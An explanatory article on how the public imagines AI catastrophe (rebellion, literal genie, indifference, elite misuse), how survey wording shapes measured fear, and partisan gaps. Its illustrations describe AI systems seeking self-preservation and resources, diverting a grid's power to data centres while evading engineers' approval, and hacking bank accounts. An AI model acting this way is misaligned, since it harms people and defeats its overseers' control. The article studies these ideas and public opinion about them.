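# How the public pictures AI catastrophe, and how political identity shapes the picture

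## Four pictures of an AI disaster

Public beliefs about AI catastrophe are the ideas that people outside the field hold about how artificial intelligence (AI) could bring disaster on a country or on humanity as a whole. The risk of the worst outcomes, human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, is called existential risk. People who fear an AI disaster differ in what they imagine. Some imagine machines that turn on their makers, and others imagine a machine that carries out a badly worded order to the letter. Still others imagine a machine that has its own purpose and no interest in people, or executives and officials who use obedient machines against everyone else. So two people can report the same level of worry to a pollster and want quite different laws.

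### Why a picture of the danger matters

Psychologists use the term mental model for a person's working idea of how something operates, which the person uses to predict what it will do and what would stop it. *Laypeople’s Affective Images of Energy Transition Pathways* says that mental models range from detailed accounts to vague fragments, and that they can include images, sounds and smells as well as beliefs about causes. A picture of catastrophe is a mental model of an AI disaster. It covers who or what acts, why, how harm follows and what would prevent it.

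Risk researchers study mental models because a mistaken one can make a useless remedy look sensible or hide a good one. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe the method in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A team first diagrams what specialists know about the causes of a harm, then conducts open-ended interviews with members of the public and compares the two. In interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, some people thought of it as a long-lasting contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump. Householders can readily get rid of radon, but anyone who believes otherwise has little reason to test for it.

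The best-documented cases come from climate change. In a survey summarised in Discover's *Americans Flunk Global Warming*, large majorities wrongly thought that the ozone hole and aerosol spray cans contribute to global warming, and many concluded that banning spray cans would help. Dryden et al. (2018) point to a subtler error. People who think of climate change as a kind of air pollution may expect a quick recovery once emissions fall, as happened with air pollution.

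Shreedhar (2026), in *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction reveal pathways for transformative sustainability action*, measured how people's beliefs about causes relate to the remedies they support. Among 739 British adults, belief that direct human activity drives the loss of species was the strongest predictor of support for sweeping change (a standardised coefficient of 0.44, where 0 would mean no relation). Belief in more remote causes, such as animal diseases or colonial history, was associated with less support (−0.20). A single survey cannot show which came first, since someone who already favours tighter rules may find human causes easier to believe in. When Shreedhar asked what people would do themselves, their view of whether an action would work mattered more than their view of the cause. How people picture a danger therefore narrows the remedies they think are worth trying,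 but does not by itself determine which they choose.

### The four pictures

Most of what the public imagines about AI disasters fits one of four pictures, and the same four questions separate them.

| Picture | Who acts? | From what motive? | How does harm follow? | What would prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | The AI | Resentment of people, or hostility to them | It attacks or subjugates them | Never building machines with a will of their own, or keeping the means to defeat them |
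| Literal genie | The AI, on human orders | None beyond the order | It does exactly what people told it to do, and the order left something out | Better instructions, testing, time to intervene |
| Indifference | The AI | An aim of its own in which people do not figure | It takes what it needs, and people are in the way | Checking and correcting its aims before it gains power, or not building it |
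| Elite misuse | Executives, officials or the very rich | Profit or power | The AI serves them at everyone else's expense | Laws, courts, elections, control spread over many hands |

The rebellion picture comes from fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for the forced labour of serfs. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers whom its managers regard as appliances. The workers rebel for the reasons slaves do, and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Films such as *The Terminator* also show machines that hate humans. The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared machines to slaves without assuming any hatred. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence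 and complete subservience do not go together. For example, a clever Greek slave must often have steered his Roman master. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that nearly all scholarly accounts of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, reject the robot uprising because it assumes machines have human emotions that nobody gave them.

Wiener's article is also the classic source for the literal-genie picture. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants wishes. A father wishes for £200 and receives it, as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Next to this Wiener set a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with bottles nobody will buy, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. In each case the stated purpose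 differs from the real one, and the machine works too fast for anyone to notice in time. (The genie of the *Arabian Nights*, whom Wiener also lists, fits badly: he has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him, which makes him more of a rebel.)

The indifference picture rests more on an argument than on a story. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out its steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. An AI system cannot reach its final goal once it is switched off, so staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, and so is acquiring resources. People who try to switch the system off, or who need the same resources, then become obstacles, and a sufficiently capable system would overcome them. It would do so without malice, which Eden compares to the way people destroy an anthill to build a motorway. In the best-known illustration, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom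 gave in 2003, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips converts the earth into paperclip factories.

Critics dispute the premises. Eden notes that one well-known version of the self-preservation argument applies only to machines that improve themselves and pursue a fixed measure of success. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

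Bostrom's paperclip maker also shows how similar the indifference picture is to the literal genie, since its programmers made a mistake when they designed its goals. A workable way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a better order would have averted the disaster. A case belongs to the literal genie if the machine was faithfully carrying out an instruction, and to indifference if it had acquired an aim that no instruction contained and would resist correction.

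In the elite misuse picture, the danger comes from the owners of an AI that does what they want. The AI doesn't need to be unusual. Wiener also feared this, and warned in a 1949 essay that the new machines, combined with the low value the factory system placed on human beings, would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". The blog BeyondTHC reproduces the passage from an article by John Markoff in the *New York Times*.

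Elite misuse differs from bad-actor misuse, in which criminals, terrorists or hostile states use AI as a weapon. Specialists often group the two together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) places both bioterrorism and the use of mass surveillance to entrench power under "malicious use". This grouping is poorly suited to studying public opinion, because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Hendrycks and colleagues propose, among other measures, restricting access to the most dangerous models. That would keep the models from terrorists but leave them with the few companies and governments that already have them, which is the outcome that people who fear elites worry about. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the two separately. Of 272 experts, 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks among their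 top three concerns, and 23.5% put the centralisation of power there.

### One blackout, told four ways

Suppose a country's grid operator puts an AI system in charge of balancing supply and demand. One January night the whole country loses power, and the outage lasts two weeks. Engineers establish that the AI opened the circuit breakers, a finding consistent with all four pictures.

In the rebellion version, the AI system came to hate its servitude and attacked the power grid, which people could least do without. The obvious response is then to take AI off the grid, bring back manual switches, and never again build a machine that could want its freedom.

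In the literal-genie version, the operator told the system to keep transformer failures as close to zero as possible. Transformers that carry no current do not burn out, so the system disconnected them all. The system's feelings are irrelevant. The operator should rewrite the instruction, test it in simulation, and require an engineer's approval before the system cuts power to a city.

Suppose instead that training had left the system with an aim nobody chose, such as getting ever more computing power for itself. It sent the country's electricity to data centres it could use, leaving homes and hospitals without power. A better instruction would not have helped, because the system was not acting on the instruction, and it would have tried to get around any need for an engineer's approval. The useful precautions are to develop methods for examining a system's aims and to refuse to connect it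 to the grid until those methods work.

In the last version, a government facing mass protests ordered the blackout and kept the lights on in its ministries and barracks. Nothing malfunctioned, so clearer instructions, the remedy in the literal-genie version, would only have helped the government get what it wanted. An emergency switch would not have helped either, because the government controlled it. A court with power over the grid might have stopped the government, as might a law that split control of the grid between several bodies. If a hostile state's hackers had caused the blackout instead, the remedies would be network security and tighter control over capable models, and the government would become the protector.

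### How specialists divide the same ground

Specialists more often use two categories than four. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, summed up expert worry as two paths: humans turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or humans lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also separates loss of control from malicious use, and adds that loss of control and catastrophe can each happen without the other. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and AI could cause a catastrophe while people remained in full control of it.

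Three of the four pictures fall roughly under loss of control, and the fourth, elite misuse, belongs with misuse by bad actors. The blackout caused by a careless instruction is an accident. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse, but their account of how AI escapes control also begins with the difficulty of saying what we want. Rebellion is a loss of control by any definition, but the picture gives the AI a motive that most specialists reject. The two-way division is adequate for deciding whether to guard against the user or the system, but too coarse to explain why one voter asks for an off switch and another for an antitrust suit.

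The four pictures also leave out two sources of catastrophe that Hendrycks and colleagues count in their own right. One is competition between companies and between countries, which can push everyone into deploying unsafe systems although nobody benefits. The other is organisational accidents, with Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle as precedents. Neither has a clear villain, human or machine. When a survey respondent complains that companies are rushing, it can be hard to tell whether they mean executives' greed or competition that no single company can leave.

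The four-way division is a way to sort evidence, not a validated scale, and no study appears to have tested all four pictures together. Existing scales measure other things. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) sorts fears by what an AI system does and where people use it, with loans, hiring and medical treatment as its test cases. *Dark future* presents a scale of conspiracy beliefs about AI, developed with 788 Turkish participants.

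Many people probably hold several of these pictures at once, on top of a general unease, rather than falling into separate camps. In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about each of 16 possible AI problems, from deepfakes to superintelligence. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the rest, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in their answers. But these ratings measure how worried people are, not what they imagine happening.

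*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Carro and Lagnado gave about 160 British and American participants one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user far more than the AI (87 against 47 on a scale of 0 to 100). When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more (74, against 50 for the user). In the third version the AI wanted money to increase its own influence, and the scores were almost the same (73 and 49). Participants distinguished a human culprit from a machine one, but, at least when assigning blame, they did not distinguish the literal genie from a machine with aims of its own. The story had no resentful machine, its human was an ordinary user with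 no special power, and Carro and Lagnado did not ask what should be done, so whether people's picture of an AI disaster affects the remedy they favor remains untested.

### Party, ideology and the partisan gap

Party means the political party a person supports, which in the United States is nearly always the Democrats or the Republicans. Ideology is where people place themselves between liberal (or progressive) and conservative. The two overlap a good deal, but some Democrats are conservative, some Republicans are liberal, and some people are conservative about taxes but liberal about social questions. Travis M. asked participants how progressive or conservative they were overall, on fiscal matters and on social matters. Their answers are evidence about ideology, and only indirect evidence about how Democrats and Republicans differ.

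A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a question. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans agreed with a statement about AI, the gap would be 15 points. The question's wording matters a great deal. The two groups could agree almost exactly on whether AI is dangerous while one was thinking of technology billionaires and the other of government surveillance.

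## How surveys and interviews bring these pictures out

Published figures for the public's fear of extinction from AI range from under 10% to over 70%. Opinion has changed over the years, but the wording of the question matters more, as three American surveys from April 2023 show. When the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) had people choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a public-awareness group, asked people to name likely causes themselves, 12% named AI. In a poll by the company YouGov, 46% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

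The low figures include only people who rank AI above other dangers. The high figures include people who, when a pollster mentions AI, agree that it might threaten humanity and say this worries them. Someone who fears an AI disaster but thinks nuclear war is more likely is included in the high figures but may not be in the low ones.

### Naming the danger unprompted

A free-recall question lets people answer without a list of options. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It recruits about 300 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, while "technology" is too vague to count. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in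 April 2024 and 24% in the most recent survey.

With 300 people, each result has a margin of error of three to five points. The step from 12% to 15% could therefore be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is far too large to be. The Observatory calls the method rough, because some participants do not take the questions seriously and others contradict themselves. It puts more weight on the trend than on the 24% figure. Readers of its report also objected that the method counts people as unaware if they know the case for AI risk well but think three other disasters are more likely.

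In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain a similar question, which was to name the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" within a century. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024, and the answers were weighted to match the adult population. Only 9% mentioned AI or robots, about as many as mentioned natural disasters (10%). Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%.

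### Choosing from a list

A list reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of. In 2023 YouGov asked the British public to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share in Elsey and Moss's free-recall study. Fewer people picked climate change from the list (38%) than named it in free recall (58%). Elsey and Moss think this is partly because most of their respondents filled all three spaces, whereas YouGov's picked about two options each. The higher share for AI is therefore stronger evidence of the list's effect, since YouGov's respondents chose fewer causes overall.

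Elsey and Moss offer two speculative explanations. People may find the idea plausible only when someone else raises it, or they may have already thought of it but feared looking silly. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll provides slight evidence for the second. It also asked people to guess how many Americans thought AI-caused extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% said they held that view themselves. People may have been hiding their own opinion, or they may have overestimated how many others shared it.

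YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes an American version of the list question. On 14–16 August 2025, 1,128 adult citizens chose up to three causes as "the most likely to cause human extinction". Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% a meteor or asteroid, and 16% "Robots / artificial intelligence". In Britain the list produced a higher figure for AI than free recall did, but this American figure is lower than the Observatory's latest free-recall figure. The two American surveys used different panels and dates, and either could explain the difference.

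Because respondents are ranking causes, their answers about AI also depend on what they think of the other causes on the list. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, a difference small enough to be chance. But 56% of Democrats picked climate change, against 12% of Republicans, and someone who has already chosen climate change has less reason to add AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that when people were asked instead how concerned they were, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. Elsey and Moss had the same problem in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to mention AI, perhaps only because so few of them mentioned climate change.

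### Putting a likelihood on it

Other pollsters ask directly how likely an AI catastrophe is. In April 2023, YouGov asked without setting a time limit, and 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Rethink Priorities set time limits in its poll of 2,444 adults that month, and 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Doubters in that poll could also answer "only slightly likely" instead of "not at all". In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control. So some people think AI is likely to escape human control but don't think it is likely to destroy humanity.

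Survey answers given as numbers can leave readers with quite different impressions depending on which figure is reported, even though numbers look more exact than words. On 2–3 June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and used 2,407 responses to estimate the views of all American adults. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people put the chance at zero. The median, with half the answers on either side, was 15%, and the mean was 26% because some people gave very high figures. A journalist could truthfully report 1%, 15% or 26% as what Americans think.

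Rethink Priorities warned that people might not grasp what their percentages implied, and that the question format could sway their answers. In a public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median college graduate gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. A follow-up with the same group listed the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked for the answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which of the two mattered, but it seems unlikely that most participants had a settled probability in mind before anyone asked. The Existential Risk Observatory also distrusts such questions, because many people it surveyed gave a probability, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no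 existential risk from AI.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. This figure is weak evidence of what the public thinks, because these people had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for alarm. The question was also broader, since it included severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and it assumed that AI development would go ahead unimpeded.

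Precise definitions make answers easier to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The survey defines a major catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, and respondents answer separate questions about a catastrophe from any source and one that AI directly causes. But a definition based on deaths doesn't show whether a respondent is imagining a machine revolt or a dictator with obedient machines.

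### What "concerned" means

The highest figures usually come from questions about concern. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which critics suspected had frightened people. So later that month YouGov polled another 1,000 citizens without the earlier question. This time it listed AI among nine possible causes and left out anyone who thought AI-caused extinction was impossible. The result was again 46%.

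So the order of the questions was not the problem. Rethink Priorities pointed to the word "concerned", which can describe how likely people think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. A respondent who thinks extinction from AI is almost impossible can still call the possibility very concerning, because extinction would be very bad.

YouGov's second poll asked about both likelihood and concern, and the answers could differ widely. While 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures were 44% and 46%, though not necessarily from the same people. Naming a particular disaster also seems to raise concern. Before the survey mentioned any cause, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although anyone worried about that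 has reason to worry about humanity ending. YouGov interpreted this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a detailed possibility as more probable than the general one that contains it. People may also just find a named disaster easier to picture.

Small changes to the rest of the sentence matter too. In 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The same year, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac named AI, asked about a potential threat rather than a certain end, and polled in September, after a round of public warnings from AI researchers, so the 32-point gap could have several causes. News reports can blur the results further, because someone who thinks AI "could"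 end humanity has not said that it probably will. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) refers to the roughly two-thirds of respondents who saw a moderate risk, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared the same day.

Researchers can avoid much of this by asking for each judgement separately. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) had 1,100 members of the public rate statements about the next ten years, including one that AI "destroys humanity", on several scales, so they could judge how likely an event was separately from how bad it would be. When Rethink Priorities asked people in April 2023 how much they worried about AI in their daily lives, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot.

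### Likely, but not a priority

People can also expect a catastrophe without treating it as a political issue. Pollsters often measure an issue's salience, or how much it matters to someone compared with other issues, by asking voters to name their top concerns. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, and 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. The share who called extinction likely but did not list AI was 25%.

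| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction from AI likely | about 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not call it likely | about 4% | about 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who expected AI to cause human extinction treated AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. That 7% was some 60 people, or about 2% of the whole sample. Rounding makes these shares rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to prioritize AI. About two-thirds of those who did prioritize it had not called extinction likely, so they were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

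"Don't care" is too strong a description of the 25%, because a voter with only two choices may pick prices and health care and still care a good deal about AI. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives. Or many of the 27% may have had no firm view and picked an answer because the pollster wanted one, which Rethink Priorities calls a pseudo-opinion. We can't tell from the poll which explanation is right, and it was taken before the warnings of September 2026. In a separate 2026 poll reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues but had gained more in importance than any other.

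The 27% is about half of the 53% in the Yahoo News poll eight months earlier. Fear is unlikely to have halved in that time, since YouGov had found concern about extinction rising during 2025. The gap is more likely due to differences in the questions and to The Argument polling registered voters instead of all adults.

### Machine or human

None of the questions so far reveals much about which of the four pictures people have in mind. A forced-choice question gets closer. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The format exaggerates the division because people who fear both must choose one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried about what people would do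 with the models.

Each of Quinnipiac's options also covers several pictures. In the blackout example, respondents who imagined a resentful or an indifferent system would choose autonomous AI. Those who imagined the literal genie would probably choose it too, although it fits badly because humans were using that system, but not to do harm. The other option, humans using AI, covers both the repressive government and the foreign hackers.

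Some questions do focus on the powerful. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 13–15 May, 78% of American adults said that AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power. This question comes closer to the elite-misuse picture than questions about "humans" in general, but it is about motives, and people can think executives are greedy for power without expecting a catastrophe.

A survey's description of AI can also put a picture in people's heads. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question three months later and got 48%. Its poll let people choose among more levels of good and harm, which may explain part of the difference, but Rethink Priorities also suspected that Monmouth's phrase had led people to imagine a hostile machine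 with a will of its own. A survey that uses such a phrase cannot measure how many people already pictured AI rebelling.

### Letting people explain

Open-ended interviews, which exposed the mistaken beliefs about radon, can reveal reasoning that tick-box questions miss. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) describes a large-scale variant. From 23 March to 3 April 2026, 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers to open questions, which the firm transcribed and sorted. This method preserves people's own comparisons and contradictions.

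Written explanations can also show why people disagree. In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities found that 26% of Americans disagreed with a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When it looked at why people disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it posed other risks. Another 8.8% expected AI to remain under human control, and 5% thought it incapable of harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough. A rating scale records all of these people as disagreeing, but a demonstration of an AI escaping human control might change the minds of those who expected it to remain under control and not those who rejected the idea of extinction.

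Open-ended answers take a long time to collect, and what they show depends on how researchers sort them. Elsey and Moss ran their British study separately because open comments would have taken too long in Rethink Priorities' larger regular survey. They had a language model assign each answer to a category, then checked its work by hand. When someone answers only "robots", a researcher has to ask a follow-up question to learn the motive behind the answer. Focus groups allow this, but their members hear one another's answers, so the whole group may adopt one person's vivid account of killer robots.

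Follow-up questions about who acted, and from what motive, would separate most of the pictures, but standard surveys stop well short of asking them.

| Type of question | What it can distinguish | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall of causes | People who think of AI unprompted from those who do not | Ignorance of the risk from a belief that other risks are greater; any of the four pictures, if the answer is just "AI" |
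| Choice from a list | AI from rival causes, once people have seen the list | A high probability from a low one; any of the four pictures |
| Stated probability | A likely catastrophe from an unlikely one, roughly | A considered estimate from a guess; any of the four pictures |
| "How concerned are you?" | Some unease from none | Likely from merely terrible; any of the four pictures |
| Top two issues | A political priority from a background belief | Indifference to AI from greater concern about something else |
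| "Autonomous AI" or "AI used by humans" | A machine culprit from a human one | Rebellion, literal genie and indifference from one another; elites from terrorists |
| Motives of AI companies | Distrust of elites from trust in them | Expecting a catastrophe from expecting ordinary greed |
| Interview with follow-up questions | All four pictures, if the interviewer asks about motive and mechanism | How common each picture is in the population, unless the sample is large and representative |

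## Pictures in which the machine is the danger

In Quinnipiac's forced-choice question, a third of Americans worried more about autonomous AI than about the people using it, but their answers don't show what kind of machine they imagined. Evidence on that has to come from focus groups, survey questions written for other purposes and, surprisingly often, people explaining why they are not worried. Someone who calls AI harmless because it has no emotions, for example, implies that a dangerous AI would have them.

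### Rebellion: a machine in the image of man

Researchers in Estonia held six focus groups, four in Estonian and two in Russian. Most of the 53 participants had no special knowledge of technology. They discussed AI in general and armed machines in particular, and watched a one-minute film in which a small tracked vehicle drives through a forest and fires on an enemy vehicle while a human operator works the controls. The researchers then used software to map which words appeared close together in the transcripts. They found an exceptionally strong link between "human" and "machine".

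Participants made sense of AI by comparing it with people, focusing mostly on what machines lack. They described machines as carrying out commands without emotion. Several worried that an armed machine might not understand a soldier raising his hands to surrender. Control was one of the five main themes. Participants opposed full autonomy, arguing that programmers make mistakes and hackers break in, and they feared that nobody would be held responsible for the damage once a machine was making the decisions.

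This is weak evidence for the rebellion picture. The groups imagined AI as human-like but without feelings, and therefore without resentment. They feared a machine that misunderstands, or one that somebody has programmed badly. The moderators had also put human control on the list of topics and asked participants to compare AI with a growing child, so the questions account for some of the talk about control and some of the closeness between the two words. The researchers suggest that people treat machines as human-like because we predict what other people will do by guessing at their intentions, and we have no other way to predict an opaque machine. If that is right, a person can sincerely deny that machines have feelings and still expect one to behave like an angry human in a crisis.

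Some Americans surveyed also picture AI as partly human. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) asked 330 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, how they would describe AI to a friend. The largest group (132) described a system that finds patterns and makes predictions, but 81, about a quarter, described a helpful, human-like companion. Another 76 described a force that disrupts jobs and social norms, and 41 described a time-saving assistant. But when participants wrote down their fears, a few mentioned AI becoming conscious, including ten of the political independents.

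*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Only 20% agreed that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, can tell right from wrong, yet 65% agreed that it "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". We don't usually hold people responsible if they cannot tell right from wrong. Some respondents may have meant that the company should answer for its product. Others may blame a machine much as they would a person, without thinking that it has a person's mind. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI system heavily when it chose to hack bank accounts, which fits the second reading.

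The idea of outright revolt appears more clearly among people who discuss AI in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract arguments about AI risk, each consisting of a conclusion and its supporting premises, from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Four guests argued that there is a risk of a hostile uprising like those in *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator*. Most guests are researchers, executives or other public figures, so these counts do not measure lay opinion, but they do show which arguments a large lay audience hears.

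### The literal genie: harm that nobody intended

The item closest to the literal genie is in the Wisconsin survey, where 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. Worry about AI in general hardly differed by party. When Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI would be for society, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two risk levels.

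However, a machine can do unintended harm without taking an order too literally. A chatbot can leave lonely people lonelier, or a data centre can push up its neighbours' electricity bills, while working as designed. The item also doesn't specify how bad the harm would be, so someone who agreed with it could have been thinking of extinction or of a problem with homework.

Respondents were also asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". 41.5% at least somewhat agreed, a third disagreed and a quarter did neither. Since 69.5% agreed that AI will do harm nobody meant, at least 11% must have agreed with both statements, and the true figure is probably higher. Holding both beliefs is roughly the picture of the literal genie, though one question was about AI in general and the other about generative AI. The survey's descriptions may also have swayed the answers,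 because respondents had read that some AI can work "without human supervision", and later that generative AI is "a tool".

The Estonian groups described a more exact case, in which a soldier tries to surrender to a machine that has orders to fight the enemy. The machine has no malice and is following those orders, but whoever wrote them did not provide for surrender, or the machine cannot recognise raised hands. One participant also imagined someone coolly programming a machine to hit any furry object called a dog. That machine is also following orders, but the order itself is cruel, so the example belongs with misuse by people.

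The podcast guests mostly bring up the literal genie to refute it. One guest argued that the story contradicts itself, because it supposes that engineers who can build an AI able to cure cancer would be too careless to define its goal properly, and that the AI would be too stupid to see that killing all the patients doesn't count as a cure. The objection is a good one against a machine like Wiener's bottle factory, which understood nothing about why anybody wants bottles. It is weaker against a system that understands what people meant, because the system can understand an intention without acting on it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what legislators meant a law to achieve and still file the return that its wording allows. The disagreement is about whether training makes a system care about what its users meant or only about whatever the training rewarded.

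### Indifference: people in the way

There is less direct evidence that lay people hold the indifference picture than there is for the other two. One sign that many may never have encountered it is a comment Rethink Priorities collected in 2023 from someone unconvinced by warnings of extinction, who could not see "why AI would want us to be extinct". In the indifference picture, AI could cause human extinction without wanting to, just as a builder can kill ants without wanting them dead.

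The comparison with ants does appear in interviews with people who have studied the argument. For a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, Jõemaa interviewed five members of online communities devoted to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people want them to. One said that a superintelligent AI might treat us as construction companies treat ants. Another thought that nearly any goal would be easier to reach "without humans in the way", unless developers had somehow made the system care about humanity. Five people who had sought out a forum on the subject are too small and self-selected a group to show how common the idea is elsewhere.

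The podcast guests made this argument more often than any other case for AI catastrophe that Koçak and colleagues catalogued, with 12 speakers making it in 14 chains. Its steps are much the same as those Swoboda and colleagues set out, but it adds the claim that most goals an AI system could have leave no place for humans.

Three guests drew the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. They thought that advanced AI might study humanity for a while, lose interest and leave us alone, so that its indifference would protect us. Whether it would depends on what the AI needs. Human indifference protects ants in a remote forest but not on a building site, and an AI system that needed large quantities of land, electricity and metals would endanger people in the same way.

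### Out of control, for reasons unstated

Lay people more often say that AI might "get out of control", a fear that fits all three pictures. Moreira and colleagues compared the 330 members of the public with the 100 people *Time* magazine named as the most influential in AI in 2023, whose hopes and fears they took from interviews the magazine published. They conclude that the American public fears AI getting out of control, whereas influential people in AI emphasise regulation, but their data are more mixed than this conclusion suggests.

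Participants began by writing down their own hopes and fears. The most common theme was lost jobs (144 mentions), followed by better medicine and other social services (74), irresponsible use (66), help with repetitive tasks (65) and misinformation (55). None of the top five themes was about machines escaping human control. "AI becoming uncontrollable" appears only in the analysis of subgroups, with 15 mentions among the most fearful white participants. Lost jobs was also the most common theme in the influencers' interviews, followed by privacy and irresponsible use.

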